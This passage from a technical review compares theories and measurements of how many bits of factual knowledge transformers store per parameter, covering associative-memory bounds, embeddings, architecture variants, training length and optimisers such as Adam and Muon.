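Let v = F/d² be the variance of the wrong scores around zero, while the correct score averages 1. To turn scores into probabilities, multiply them all by a number β, take the exponential of each and divide by the sum. A correct answer then gains β nats on average. The spread of the wrong scores costs β²v/2 nats, because the average exponential of bell-shaped scores with variance β²v is e^(β²v/2). The credit per fact is therefore

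β − β²v/2,

which is highest at β = 1/v, where it equals 1/(2v) = d²/(2F). For all F facts together, the credit is d²/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per weight. This holds at any load above 1/2, where the Hebbian matrix gets many answers wrong.

Counting by loss raises the Hebbian rule's capacity from 0.18 to 0.72 bits. The best matrix seems to gain much less. Its capacity is 0.82 bits in the shortlist results of Barnfield and colleagues, where the correct answer only has to rank near the top.

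Partial credit also adds little to the capacity measured in the biography models. Allen-Zhu and Li found near-perfect recall in models that held up to 1.8 bits per parameter, so a count without partial credit would still give the transformers about 2.5 times the matrix's 0.72 bits per parameter.

Names account for another part of the gap. The biography figure includes the information about which names occur, while the matrix theory does not count information about inputs. In a dataset of a million people, names make up 13% of the bits, so if the total is 2 bits per parameter, the attributes alone account for about 1.73. This is still 1.8 times the finite-size figure of 0.97, a factor that remains to be explained (own calculation).

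### Nonlinearity and depth

A linear matrix is a poor model of a transformer when there are few possible answers. The matrix's bits per weight then fall towards zero as the width grows, but when Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers to predict binary digits, capacity still grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Nonlinear layers and trained embeddings could both contribute to this difference.

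It is unknown whether nonlinearity also raises the constant for many answers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block with a nonlinear MLP can store F facts with a number of MLP parameters proportional to F log F, provided the attention layer delivers a sufficiently clean signal. The proof does not determine the factor of proportionality. Experiments with one-layer transformers confirmed the predicted growth.

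The measurements differ on how much the MLP matters. Tan and colleagues found that MLP adapters stored 51% more than attention adapters of about the same size. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that transformers without any MLP layers also come close to two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Because attention is also nonlinear, this result rules out only the MLP, not nonlinearity in general, as a necessary cause.

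In the theory of Giorlandino and colleagues, splitting a matrix into two low-rank factors raises the constant to as much as 1.44 bits per parameter, even without nonlinearity. Attention layers contain such factor pairs, so this might explain part of the gap. But the adapters show the opposite trend, with those on all layers storing 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 and 3.40 at rank 16. The theory does not strictly apply to them, because it assumes a standalone memory whose rank grows with the width.

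Depth is unlikely to explain the gap. In the 16-bit runs of Morris and colleagues, models with one, two, four and eight layers averaged 3.5, 3.8, 3.4 and 3.3 bits per parameter (own calculation). The one-layer models already stored about five times as much as the linear theory allows. The 12-layer models of Nguyen and colleagues stored twice as much per parameter as their one-layer models, but they also had a different MLP design and trained for more steps.

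### Trained embeddings and a claim of exponential capacity

The matrix theory keeps the embeddings random and fixed, while transformers train them. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that models with trained embeddings can do far better than linear scaling. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts such as (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest width at which a model recalled every fact. They tuned the training settings extensively in each search and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times per run.

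Across 11 dataset sizes from 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew as the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of facts grew exponentially with width. A statistical test rejected a power law and the other alternatives. Basareh and colleagues attribute the linear scaling in earlier work to short training and limited tuning.

Their result is compatible with linear scaling if the embeddings count as parameters (own calculation). A one-layer model of width d in their experiments has 12d² + 15d weights outside the embeddings, plus d embedding parameters for each entity and relation. At a width of 32, there are 12,768 non-embedding weights. Even if each stored 16 bits, together they could hold only about 20,500 facts with 1,000 possible answers each. To store more, the model has to use its embeddings.

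F facts contain F log₂ M bits. If the width grows as ln F, the weights outside the embeddings grow only as (ln F)², far too slowly to hold that information. The embedding table must therefore hold nearly all of it and grow roughly in proportion to F log₂ M. The vocabulary in these experiments grows with the number of facts, so the logarithmic law describes the width a model needs as its vocabulary grows, not its total number of parameters.

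Trained embeddings cannot hold most of the knowledge in the larger biography models. In the smallest standard GPT-2, the 3,275 embeddings in use account for 2.5 million of the 88 million parameters. Even at the ceiling of 16 bits per parameter, they could hold only 40 million of the 176 million bits that the model stores at two bits per parameter (own calculation).

The random-string models lead to the same conclusion. Embeddings make up 82% of the parameters in Morris and colleagues' smallest model and 8% in one with eight layers and a width of 256 (own calculation). These models stored 3.9 and 3.7 bits per parameter, respectively. If embeddings stored much more or much less per parameter than other weights, the two figures should have differed more.

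Training could still help indirectly, by producing embeddings that interfere less with one another in the other layers. The thresholds in Barnfield et al. and Giorlandino et al. do not cover this case, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Embeddings that the matrix gets free

The way parameters are counted favours the matrix. At a width of 1,000, the theory's count includes the matrix's million weights but not the 93 million numbers in the embeddings of the 46,500 facts that fit (own calculation). These numbers are random and contain no information about the facts, but the matrix works only if each input has its own vector, nearly unrelated to the others.

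A transformer has to build these vectors itself. In the biographies, a name consists of three parts, chosen from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000, and the model sees those parts as tokens. Adding up the embeddings of the parts is not enough, as a small example shows (own calculation). Suppose Ada Stone and Ben Reed were born in Lagos, while Ada Reed and Ben Stone were born in Lima. If each full name is the sum of its parts, then

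Ada Stone + Ben Reed = Ada Reed + Ben Stone,

since both sides contain the same four vectors. With a linear matrix, the lead of Lagos over Lima must therefore add up to the same total on both sides. But it has to be positive for both people on the left and negative for both on the right, which is impossible.

The model therefore needs a nonlinear step that gives each combination of names its own vector, and the weights for this step count towards its parameter total. One vector can serve all six facts about a person, so the step needs fewer weights per fact. No one appears to have measured how many weights the step uses, but including them makes the gap harder to explain. Transformers store more bits per parameter than the matrix, even though the matrix is given its input vectors and its total includes no weights for producing them.

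*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies a related trade-off between embeddings and other weights, using questions that link several facts, such as where the mayor of a person's home town was born. It proves that a transformer answering such questions without writing down intermediate steps needs a minimum number of bits in its attention and MLP weights. This minimum falls as the number of bits in each token's embedding rises.

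### No derivation of the value two

A matrix in which every fact has its own answer can store a number of bits proportional to its number of weights, and the measured capacity of transformers also grows in proportion to their number of parameters. The formula for the matrix includes a logarithm only when capacity is counted in facts instead of bits, because each additional fact also adds a possible answer, which slightly increases the number of bits in every fact.

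The order of magnitude also agrees, since every constant for a trained model in the table is within a factor of six of 0.72. This is only weak evidence that transformers store facts the way a linear matrix does, because memories that work quite differently, such as the perceptron, also store about one or two bits per weight.

No theory appears to derive the value of two bits per parameter for language models. The biography and random-string experiments together give a measured range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they know, describes this range as a "theoretical link" between size and knowledge. The theory closest to real transformers, *MLPs are Hebbians*, gives only the rate at which the required number of parameters grows.

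## How architecture changes capacity

Most transformer designs store about the same number of bits per parameter after long training, but some need more training to reach that level. With 1,000 exposures per fact, Allen-Zhu and Li measured close to two bits per parameter in models with and without MLP layers. With 100 exposures, standard models stored more than 1.5 times as many bits per parameter as models without MLPs. Theory explains why both attention and MLP layers can store facts, but most of it does not cover how fast these layers learn.

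### Storing facts in attention or in the MLP

A single matrix maps one input vector to one answer, but a question about a fact usually has two relevant parts, a subject and a relation, with other words around them. Nichani and colleagues model this with prompts that contain one subject, such as France, and one relation, such as "capital", among random filler tokens. With S subjects and K relations, there are F = SK facts. Each relation has up to M possible answers, and no answer belongs to two relations.

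Their transformer has one layer of attention heads followed by an MLP, and its embeddings are random and fixed. Each head assigns a weight to every token in the prompt, multiplies each token's embedding by a value matrix and an output matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. Attention has 4hd parameters, where h is the total width of all heads, and the MLP has 2md, where m is the number of hidden units.

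Nichani and colleagues construct two sets of weights that answer every question correctly. In both, each attention head first filters out the filler by attending only to its own list of subjects and relations. Interference limits the length of each list, so the heads need a total width of about S + K.

One construction stores the facts in the value and output matrices, which turn a subject into the sum of all its answers and a relation into the sum of all answers it allows. For example, "France" might produce Paris + euro, and "capital" might produce Paris + Tokyo. Paris then appears twice in the total and every other answer once, so Paris scores highest. The method fails if two relations share answers. For someone born in Lagos who works in Lima, both cities would appear twice, whether the question was about birthplace or workplace.

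The other construction stores the facts in the MLP. Attention passes on the sum of the subject and relation embeddings, and the MLP maps each sum to its answer. The table gives the conditions for perfect recall, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Facts in attention | Facts in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Total head width h | at least S + K | at least S + K |
| Embedding width d | at least K and at least M | a power of a logarithm is enough |
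| MLP | not needed | md at least F; m at least the number of facts that share one answer |

Storing facts in the MLP takes a number of MLP parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts. Storing them in attention requires attention parameters in roughly the same proportion, provided there are at least as many relations (K) as answers per relation (M). With fewer relations, the attention route needs more parameters, by a factor of about M/K.

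Nichani and colleagues also trained such models on facts with equal numbers of subjects and relations and eight answers per relation. Across many combinations of head width and MLP width, the number of facts recalled with 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the total parameter count. On a set of 1,024 facts, MLP and attention parameters could replace each other, as long as attention was large enough to find the subject and the relation.

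### The cost of long prompts

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) work out when gradient descent succeeds on a simpler task. Each prompt consists of L random tokens, one of which is marked by an added vector. The model has to find the marked token and give its answer. Every token has its own answer, so the number of facts F equals the vocabulary size.

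The model again has one attention layer and random, fixed embeddings. Training consists of three gradient steps on T example prompts. With an MLP of m hidden units, whose first layer stays random, the trained model answers almost every prompt correctly if, up to logarithmic factors,

1/(F L²) > 1/(T √L · d · min(d, L)) + 1/(T √(F d) · min(d, L)) + 1/(T d √m).

The left side measures how strongly training directs attention towards the marker. It falls quickly as L grows because untrained attention spreads evenly over all L positions, so the marked token makes up only 1/L of what the memory receives. The three terms on the right are errors from, in order, the limited number of examples, the nonzero average of the token vectors, and the random weights in the MLP. A model without an MLP has only the first two.

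All the errors shrink as T and d grow, so a wider model needs fewer examples. A particular case shows the effect of prompt length L (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms). The MLP has m = d² hidden units and md = F, the smallest size that can hold the facts. Training also needs at least about F examples, since every token must appear as the marked one. With only that many examples, the third error term limits L to about d, the cube root of F, which is 37 tokens for 50,000 facts.

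Beyond this length, doubling L requires either four times as many examples or eight times as many parameters. A model without an MLP can handle longer prompts, up to about 860 tokens in this example, but it needs an embedding width of 224 instead of 37.

For short prompts, training can therefore reach the best possible capacity with close to the minimum amount of data. Vural and colleagues also prove a lower bound, with a similar dependence on data, width and length, for any method that learns only from the gradients of the untrained model. When they trained models for longer, to a low loss, the required number of parameters still grew with prompt length in a similar way.

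### Measurements with different layers

Allen-Zhu and Li ran their biography experiments on several architectures. The table compares each with a standard GPT-2, which stores about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures and about one after 100.

| Design | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs a quarter of the usual size | About the same | About the same |
| No MLPs | About the same | More than 1.5 times lower |
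| LLaMA and Mistral designs | About the same, except in very small models | About 1.3 times lower |
| 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |
| A single layer | Slightly lower | Lower, with a wider gap |

A standard GPT-2 layer of width d has 4d² attention weights and 8d² MLP weights. A model of the same width without MLPs has about a third as many weights and stores about a third as many bits, so its capacity per parameter hardly changes.

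The theorem for the attention route predicts that attention alone can hold the facts, but its construction is much less efficient than the trained models (own calculation). The university attribute in the biographies has 300 possible answers, so the attention route would need at least 4 × 300 = 1,200 attention parameters per person. The models without MLPs needed about 27 per person, since each person accounts for about 55 bits in a dataset of a million people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient size rather than the smallest one. The theorem also doesn't cover models that have several layers and must put names together from several tokens, as the trained models do.

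### Gated MLPs

The LLaMA and Mistral families of language models use gated MLPs. A standard MLP computes Vσ(Wx) from its input x, while a gated MLP computes V(σ(W₁x) · (W₂x)), where · multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

These designs differ from GPT-2 in several other ways, including their tokenizers and activation functions. Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA step by step towards GPT-2 to find out which difference matters at 100 exposures. In large models, replacing the gated MLPs with standard ones clearly raised the capacity ratio, even though they reported the best of three learning rates for the gated version and used only one for the standard version. Changing the activation function or normalisation made no noticeable difference. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that gated MLPs are less stable in training and so need more time.

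At 1,000 exposures, LLaMA fell slightly behind only in models with fewer than 10 million parameters. LLaMA uses separate input and output embeddings, which make up a large share of such a small model. Most of the gap disappeared when the input and output shared the same embeddings.

*MLPs are Hebbians* has the theory closest to this design. It proves that the required number of MLP parameters grows as F log F for a bilinear MLP, which is a gated MLP without the function σ. Gating therefore need not worsen the growth rate, which is consistent with the measurements at 1,000 exposures. The proof constructs the weights directly and does not cover how long they take to learn. The limit it sets on noise from the attention layer becomes stricter as the number of facts grows relative to the width.

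### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP with many small ones, called experts. A router sends each token to only one or a few of them, which saves computation. Allen-Zhu and Li used 32 experts per layer with d hidden units each. Each expert has 2d² weights, so the experts in a layer have 64d² in total, and each token uses one expert. Including the 4d² attention weights, a token uses 6d² of the layer's 68d² weights, or 8.8%.

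At 1,000 exposures, the mixture-of-experts models stored about 1.5 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, while GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much. Dividing the same total by only the parameters that a single token uses gives about 17 bits per parameter (own calculation). A 16-bit weight cannot hold 17 bits, so different experts must hold different facts.

The theory of MLP memories may explain why the loss is so small (own argument). Suppose the router always sends the same question to the same expert and divides the questions evenly. Each expert then has to store 1/32 of the facts with 1/32 of the hidden units, so the experts together need the same number of parameters as one large MLP.

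The theory does not explain the remaining factor of 1.3. One cause may be that a trained router divides facts among the experts much less evenly than chance would. If the router assigned a million facts at random, each expert would get about 31,250, with typical deviations of only 0.6% (own calculation). Limits on how many tokens an expert can process at once may also contribute.

### Depth

Depth made little difference to the capacity ratio in the biography experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that removing the last layer from models close to their capacity could erase a share of their knowledge much larger than that layer's share of the model, although they give no figures. Knowledge in a deep model therefore seems to depend on several layers working together, whereas the theory of Nichani and colleagues covers only one layer.

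Basareh and colleagues tested depth more directly. They fixed the width at eight and searched for the largest set of random facts that a model could recall perfectly. A 16-layer model recalled 6.6 times as many facts as a one-layer model, so capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers.

This does not mean the extra layers store fewer bits per parameter. In these experiments, each entity has its own token, so a larger set of facts also requires a larger embedding table. The last two columns below include the embedding table and are this report's own calculations from the measured capacities.

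| Layers | Facts recalled | Parameters outside the embeddings | All parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 900 | 2,900 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 1,800 | 6,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 3,500 | 10,400 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 7,000 | 15,800 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 14,000 | 26,900 | 1.9 |

For example, 4,850 facts with three relations involve about 1,617 entities. Each fact holds log₂ 1,617, or 10.7 bits, which gives 51,700 bits in total. Dividing by 26,900 parameters gives 1.9 bits per parameter.

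Bits per parameter decline somewhat beyond four layers, but incomplete training could be the reason. All models had the same limit of 40,000 training steps. The median one-layer run needed about half of them, while deeper models needed 77% to 91%. Basareh and colleagues suggest a higher limit might raise the capacity of the deeper models.

### The smallest width that is enough

In the one-layer models of Basareh and colleagues, the smallest width sufficient to store the facts grows only as the logarithm of their number. This law does not count the embeddings, whose share of all parameters rises from 25% at 45 facts to 99% at 49,920 facts.

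Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues report that capacity rises from 0.72 bits per parameter in the smallest models and levels off between 2.04 and 2.19 at the six largest dataset sizes. The larger models therefore follow the linear law, with almost the same constant as in the biography experiments.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* explains how such a narrow model can work. In its construction, each subject's embedding has one block per relation, which encodes the answer for that relation. The MLP only selects the block for the relation being queried. For S subjects and K relations, a width of about 6K log S is enough. The total parameter count is similar to that of an associative memory, but most of the parameters are in the embeddings.

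Trained models behaved in much the same way. A trained MLP was frozen, and the subjects were given new embeddings for an entirely new set of facts. The MLP still selected the right answers, so it did not hold the facts itself.

When the embedding table holds nearly everything, we learn little about the other weights. We can learn more from a further experiment by Basareh and colleagues, which kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the mix of entities and relations. With fewer entities, the embedding table has fewer rows, and the model needs more width. We calculated the last two columns for this report.

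| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | Share of parameters outside the embeddings | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 6% | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 44% | 2.1 |
| 144 | 64 | 46.3 | 73% | 1.8 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 74% | 1.8 |

The capacity stays close to two bits per parameter while the share of parameters outside the embeddings rises from 1% to 74%. For the model in the bottom row, the embeddings alone would have to hold 7 bits per parameter to store all the facts, far more than any of these models stores on average. The attention and MLP weights therefore probably hold a large part of the knowledge, at a similar density.

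The logarithmic law for the width cannot hold if the vocabulary stays the same size (own calculation). In the biographies, the vocabulary can stay fixed as people are added, because new names can combine existing tokens. The embedding table then grows only in proportion to the width d, while the other weights in each layer grow as d². To hold F facts at a fixed number of bits per weight, a model of fixed depth must therefore eventually widen roughly as the square root of F.

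Too little tuning can also make an architecture's capacity appear to grow more slowly with width than it does. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew as a power of the number of facts, with an exponent of 0.73 to 0.77. The logarithmic law appeared only after they also tuned settings such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule.

When the width experiment was repeated with OLMo-3, a newer design with gated MLPs, the model needed a width of only 6 to store 6,240 facts, compared with an average of 14.3 for GPT-2. The facts contain 68,780 bits, and an embedding table of width 6 has about 12,500 numbers. The capacity is thus about 5.3 bits per parameter if input and output share one table, or 2.7 if each has its own (own calculation). Both values exceed GPT-2's 2.1 bits on the same data. Gating evidently doesn't prevent high capacity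 when training is long and well tuned, at least in these tiny models. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the gain may have nothing to do with gating.

### Looped transformers

Zhu and colleagues found that running the same layers several times did not raise capacity in their looped models. This is expected from the counting argument, because reusing a weight adds no room for information.

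Looping does help when a model has to combine facts. Zhu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic modulo 23, in expressions of up to 24 operations and without written intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, a two-layer model was right 8% of the time, and the same two layers run six times were right 78% of the time. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation but has six times as many layers, was right 35% of the time.

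A construction in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* suggests one reason. An ordinary transformer can answer a question that links k facts by looking up one fact in each of k layers, but each of these layers then needs its own table of all the facts. If the layers share weights, one table could in principle serve every step (own argument).

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, measured how much of a fact can be decoded after each pass through the block. They trained models that run an 11-layer block of width 192 four or eight times, using biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people. They then fitted a simple decoder to the model's internal state after each pass and compared its loss with that of a uniform guess.

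By the last pass, the decoders recovered about 95% to 97% of the bits, regardless of the number of people or passes. With 20,000 people, the decodable information reached 95% of its final value about halfway through the passes. With 100,000 people, it reached that level later, after 94% of the passes in the four-pass models and 84% in the eight-pass models.

When Massoli and colleagues trained the models to give the answer after every pass, nearly all the information was available after the first pass in all eight configurations they tried. Storing more facts therefore does not necessarily cause the delay, and the extra passes are not needed to retrieve an individual fact.

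These models were probably not full. They have about 5.5 million parameters, and the largest dataset contains about 5.5 million bits, or one bit per parameter (own calculation). The nearly identical final scores show that looping did not interfere with storage at this load, but they do not measure maximum capacity. The measurements of Zhu and colleagues are more informative about that maximum.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar division on ordinary benchmarks. Looping improved mathematical reasoning but did little for commonsense questions, which require more stored knowledge. Adding memory banks, which provide extra parameters, narrowed the gap on commonsense questions. The results are preliminary, and it is unclear whether they extend to models with billions of parameters.

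### Linear models and Canon layers

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Linear-attention and state-space models instead keep a summary of fixed size and update it with every token. This summary holds information from the current text, while facts from training remain in the weights, as in a transformer. The capacity theorems for transformers do not cover these models.

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared such models with transformers on 50,000 to 2 million biographies, with 100 exposures to each. He also added Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours. The main version computes a trainable weighted sum over four positions and adds it to the original vector. It can go before or inside the attention and MLP layers and needs few extra parameters.

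Canon layers matter for a fair comparison because some linear models already contain something similar. Mamba2, a state-space model, has a built-in step that mixes neighbouring tokens. Without it, Mamba2's performance across the test tasks fell to that of a simpler linear-attention model. When all the designs had full Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but transformers could link two to four times as many reasoning steps.

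Canon layers also recovered some of the capacity that transformers lose with gated MLPs or mixtures of experts. Allen-Zhu attributes this to more efficient and stable training, which fits the earlier finding that the capacity loss from gating largely disappears at 1,000 exposures. The 40% advantage of the linear models may likewise come from faster learning rather than a higher capacity limit, since the comparison used only 100 exposures.

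## How training duration changes capacity

Transformers need many exposures to a fact before they store it efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a peak capacity of at least two bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and at least one bit with 100. In theory, an associative memory can store a fact after a single exposure, so theory and measurement differ much more on training time than on final capacity.

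The runs with 100 exposures covered 50,000 to 20 million people. They required careful tuning of the learning rate, which had little effect on the result with 1,000 exposures.

With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, a model stores about half as many bits per parameter, so it needs about twice as many parameters to store the same facts. Training computation grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the larger model takes about a fifth of the computation (own calculation). The shorter training is therefore more efficient if model size is not a constraint.

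### How capacity levels off

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured how capacity grows with the number of epochs (full passes through the data). They trained language models with the Qwen architecture on a table of attributes, such as founding date and longitude, for ten million real companies. Each fact had one fixed wording, which the model saw once per epoch. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly.

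For a model of fixed size, capacity followed the curve

C(E) = C* − A e^(−BE),

where E is the number of epochs, C* is the limit, and A and B are fitted constants. Each further epoch closes the same share of the remaining gap. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 epochs. As a check, Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than the estimated limit, and it still had not memorised them all after 3,000 epochs. Below about 35 epochs, the model could memorise almost no facts to the 95% standard.

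The two biography results alone can't show whether capacity has a limit (own calculation). If capacity follows the curve above, starting from zero at 35 exposures, passing through one bit per parameter at 100 and levelling off at two, it would reach 1.9 bits at 300 exposures. A power law through the same two measurements would give 1.4 bits at 300 exposures, but four bits at 10,000. The company data favour the curve with a limit, although its constants may differ for biographies.

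Models trained for fewer than 35 epochs appear to store little or nothing partly because of how they are scored. A model that has narrowed a founding date down to two candidates has learnt most of the information. Allen-Zhu and Li's method would count that partial knowledge, but the 95% standard does not.

Lu and colleagues found a similar linear relation between model size and capacity for facts from Wikidata, a public database. They estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters outside the embeddings, or 67 per fact, to memorise all 15 billion Wikidata facts in 100 epochs. If a typical fact holds 10 to 20 bits, the model would store only 0.15 to 0.3 bits per parameter (own calculation), compared with about one for biographies after 100 exposures. The strict standard probably accounts for some of the difference, and the estimate is an extrapolation from far smaller models.

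Restating a fact does not always count as another exposure to it. Lu and colleagues trained models for 1,000 epochs to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from its representative. The models memorised these reversed pairs no better than two unrelated sets of facts of the same size. The same was true when one set could be derived from the other, such as companies' longitudes and the differences between them. Learning one attribute of a company helped the models memorise another only when the two were closely correlated, such as the company's type and the code for that type.

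The timing of exposures also affects how much a model retains. When a model learnt two types of facts one after the other, learning the second type overwrote much of what it had learnt about the first. Rare facts are especially vulnerable because the model goes through more training on other facts before it sees them again.

### How a fact gains weight in a matrix

A single matrix trained by gradient descent also shows diminishing returns and overwriting. Cabannes and colleagues calculate how much each exposure adds to a fact's storage weight q in the Hebbian sum.

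One gradient step on a single fact adds approximately γ(1 − p) to its storage weight, where γ is the learning rate, or step size, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A fact that the model already predicts with confidence therefore gains almost nothing. If interference is small and there are M possible answers, 1 − p is about 1/(1 + e^q/M), and each exposure changes the weight according to

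q → q + γ / (1 + e^q/M).

The weight grows quickly at first and then only as the logarithm of the number of exposures. The table applies the rule to five possible answers (own calculation).

| Exposures | Weight at γ = 0.1 | Weight at γ = 1 | Weight at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 10.9 |

A fact with 1,000 exposures has 74 times the weight of a fact with one exposure at a step size of 0.1, but only 1.3 times at a step size of 10. Large steps thus weight all facts almost equally, which uses the matrix better than weighting them by frequency.

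Cabannes and colleagues compare the resulting weights with powers of the frequency, p(x)^ρ. In their example with a = 2, step sizes of 0.001, 0.1 and 10 correspond to ρ = 1, 0.35 and 0.05, respectively. With few possible answers, the error exponent is (a−1)/(2ρa), so raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.1 would improve it from 0.25 to 0.71 (own calculation).

The rule matched actual training when the width and the number of inputs were both 100. It failed at a width of 10, where interference is too strong to ignore.

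In a matrix too narrow for all its facts, large update steps can erase facts stored earlier. Cabannes and colleagues show this with ten inputs, five answers and a width of five. Two random unit vectors of that width typically have a dot product of about 0.45, so an update for a new fact changes the score of an unrelated answer to an unrelated input by about γ(1 − p) × 0.45 × 0.45. For a fact the matrix has never seen, that is about 1.7 at a step size γ of 10 and 0.017 at a step size of 0.1 (own calculation). The small step leaves the other facts nearly intact, but rare facts then appear too seldom to gain a useful weight.

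One remedy is to start with large steps, while the matrix still has room, and reduce them later. After the reduction, only very frequent facts can displace others. Even without this schedule, larger steps generally gave lower errors in the simulations.

### Small batches and Adam

Training usually updates the model once per batch of examples. If a fact appears ten times in ten separate steps, each update depends on what the matrix already stores, and with γ = 1 the fact's weight rises to 3.6. If all ten appearances fall into one batch, each adds as much as a first appearance would, and the weight rises to 8.3, ten times that of a fact that appears once (own calculation). The gap in weight between frequent and rare facts is therefore larger with large batches than with small ones.

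In simulations by Cabannes and colleagues, training on many small batches gave lower errors than training on a single large batch with the same total number of examples. This advantage is hard to use when training large language models, because big batches make better use of hardware and big steps can make training unstable.

The optimiser Adam is a partial substitute. It rescales the update of each entry in the matrix, so entries with small gradients change about as much as those with large ones. Adam uses only the sign of each gradient entry when its averaging over past steps is switched off. Adam reduced the error in simulations with large batches, and so did layer normalisation, which rescales the matrix's output vector to a fixed length. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that both work by making the storage weights more equal.

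Allen-Zhu and Li trained their biography models with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also uses this kind of rescaling, and the models still needed hundreds of exposures.

### Muon and other spectral optimisers

Muon, a more recent optimiser, splits the gradient matrix into its singular directions and sets all their singular values to about one, which equalises whole directions instead of individual entries. Kim and colleagues study its effect on their associative memory, where every fact has its own answer and the facts' frequencies follow Zipf's law.

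In an ordinary gradient, the most common facts produce a few very large singular values. At least half of the singular values are no larger than about d^(−a), and the signal from rarer facts lies mostly in the directions with these small values. Muon amplifies those directions by a factor of about d^a, so rarer facts can outscore the interference. With unlimited data, one Muon step recovers about the d^(1+1/(2a)) most common facts, d times as many as one step of gradient descent. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, recovers no more than Muon in its first step.

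After t steps, Muon recovers d^(2 − (1 − 1/(2a))^t) facts. As t grows, the exponent approaches 2, so the number of facts approaches the d² that the matrix can hold. Gradient descent starts more slowly. The number of facts it recovers grows by a factor of d^(1/(2a)) per step until it reaches d, then follows the same rule as Muon. The table applies these formulas to a = 2 and a width of d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculation).

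| Step | Gradient descent: exponent of d | Facts | Muon: exponent of d | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.25 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 32 | 1.44 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 180 | 1.58 | 54,000 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.68 | 110,000 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5,600 | 1.76 | 190,000 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 110,000 | 1.90 | 500,000 |

At a = 2, gradient descent is always four steps behind Muon, so Muon speeds up training without raising the final capacity. To keep this pace, gradient descent has to increase its step size over time, which Kim and colleagues found numerically unstable.

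The one-step results are proved rigorously. The results for several steps rely on the simplifying assumption that the matrix has learnt each fact either completely or not at all. Simulations of Muon without this assumption agreed well with the predicted exponents, except when a was small and the number of steps was large. After up to 500 steps, the capacity came close to growing as d².

Muon needs large batches to show this advantage, because a single step can't store facts that are missing from the batch. Gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at about √d examples, or 32 for a width of d = 1,000, while Muon continues to benefit up to about d^(a+1/2) examples, or 30 million at the same width for a = 2 (own calculation).

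Kim and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to recall pairs of tokens from earlier in the same text. Muon and AdamW had about the same accuracy when all tokens were equally common. As token frequencies became more uneven, AdamW's accuracy dropped much more than Muon's. The task tests recall from the prompt, so it is unclear whether Muon would reduce the number of exposures needed to store facts in the weights.

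### Learning the type of answer first

Early exposures to a fact may teach a transformer which answers fit the relation rather than the fact itself. Nichani and colleagues prove that this happens first for prompts that combine a subject and a relation, if there are many more subjects than relations. In this phase, which they call a hallucination stage, the model gives an answer that fits the relation regardless of the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a random capital.

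Models learn relations first because each relation occurs with many subjects and so appears more often in training. In one experiment with 16 subjects and four relations, each relation appeared four times as often as each subject. Each relation had its own eight possible answers, for a total of 32. The loss started at 5 bits (log₂ 32), stayed near 3 bits (log₂ 8) for a while, and then fell to zero. The loss values were converted to bits for this report.

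The proof covers a simplified attention layer whose token embeddings are all perpendicular to one another. Nichani and colleagues observed a similar plateau in a model with standard attention and random embeddings.

A model on this plateau would have a capacity ratio near zero for attribute values, because Allen-Zhu and Li give no credit for knowing only the list of possible answers. The plateau may help explain why the first exposures to a fact add so little. But its length in exposures can't be derived from the theorem, so the theorem can't explain the difference between 100 and 1,000 exposures.

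### One exposure or a thousand

The associative-memory theory's error term for limited data, about T^(−1+1/a) after T draws, assumes that one appearance of a fact is enough.

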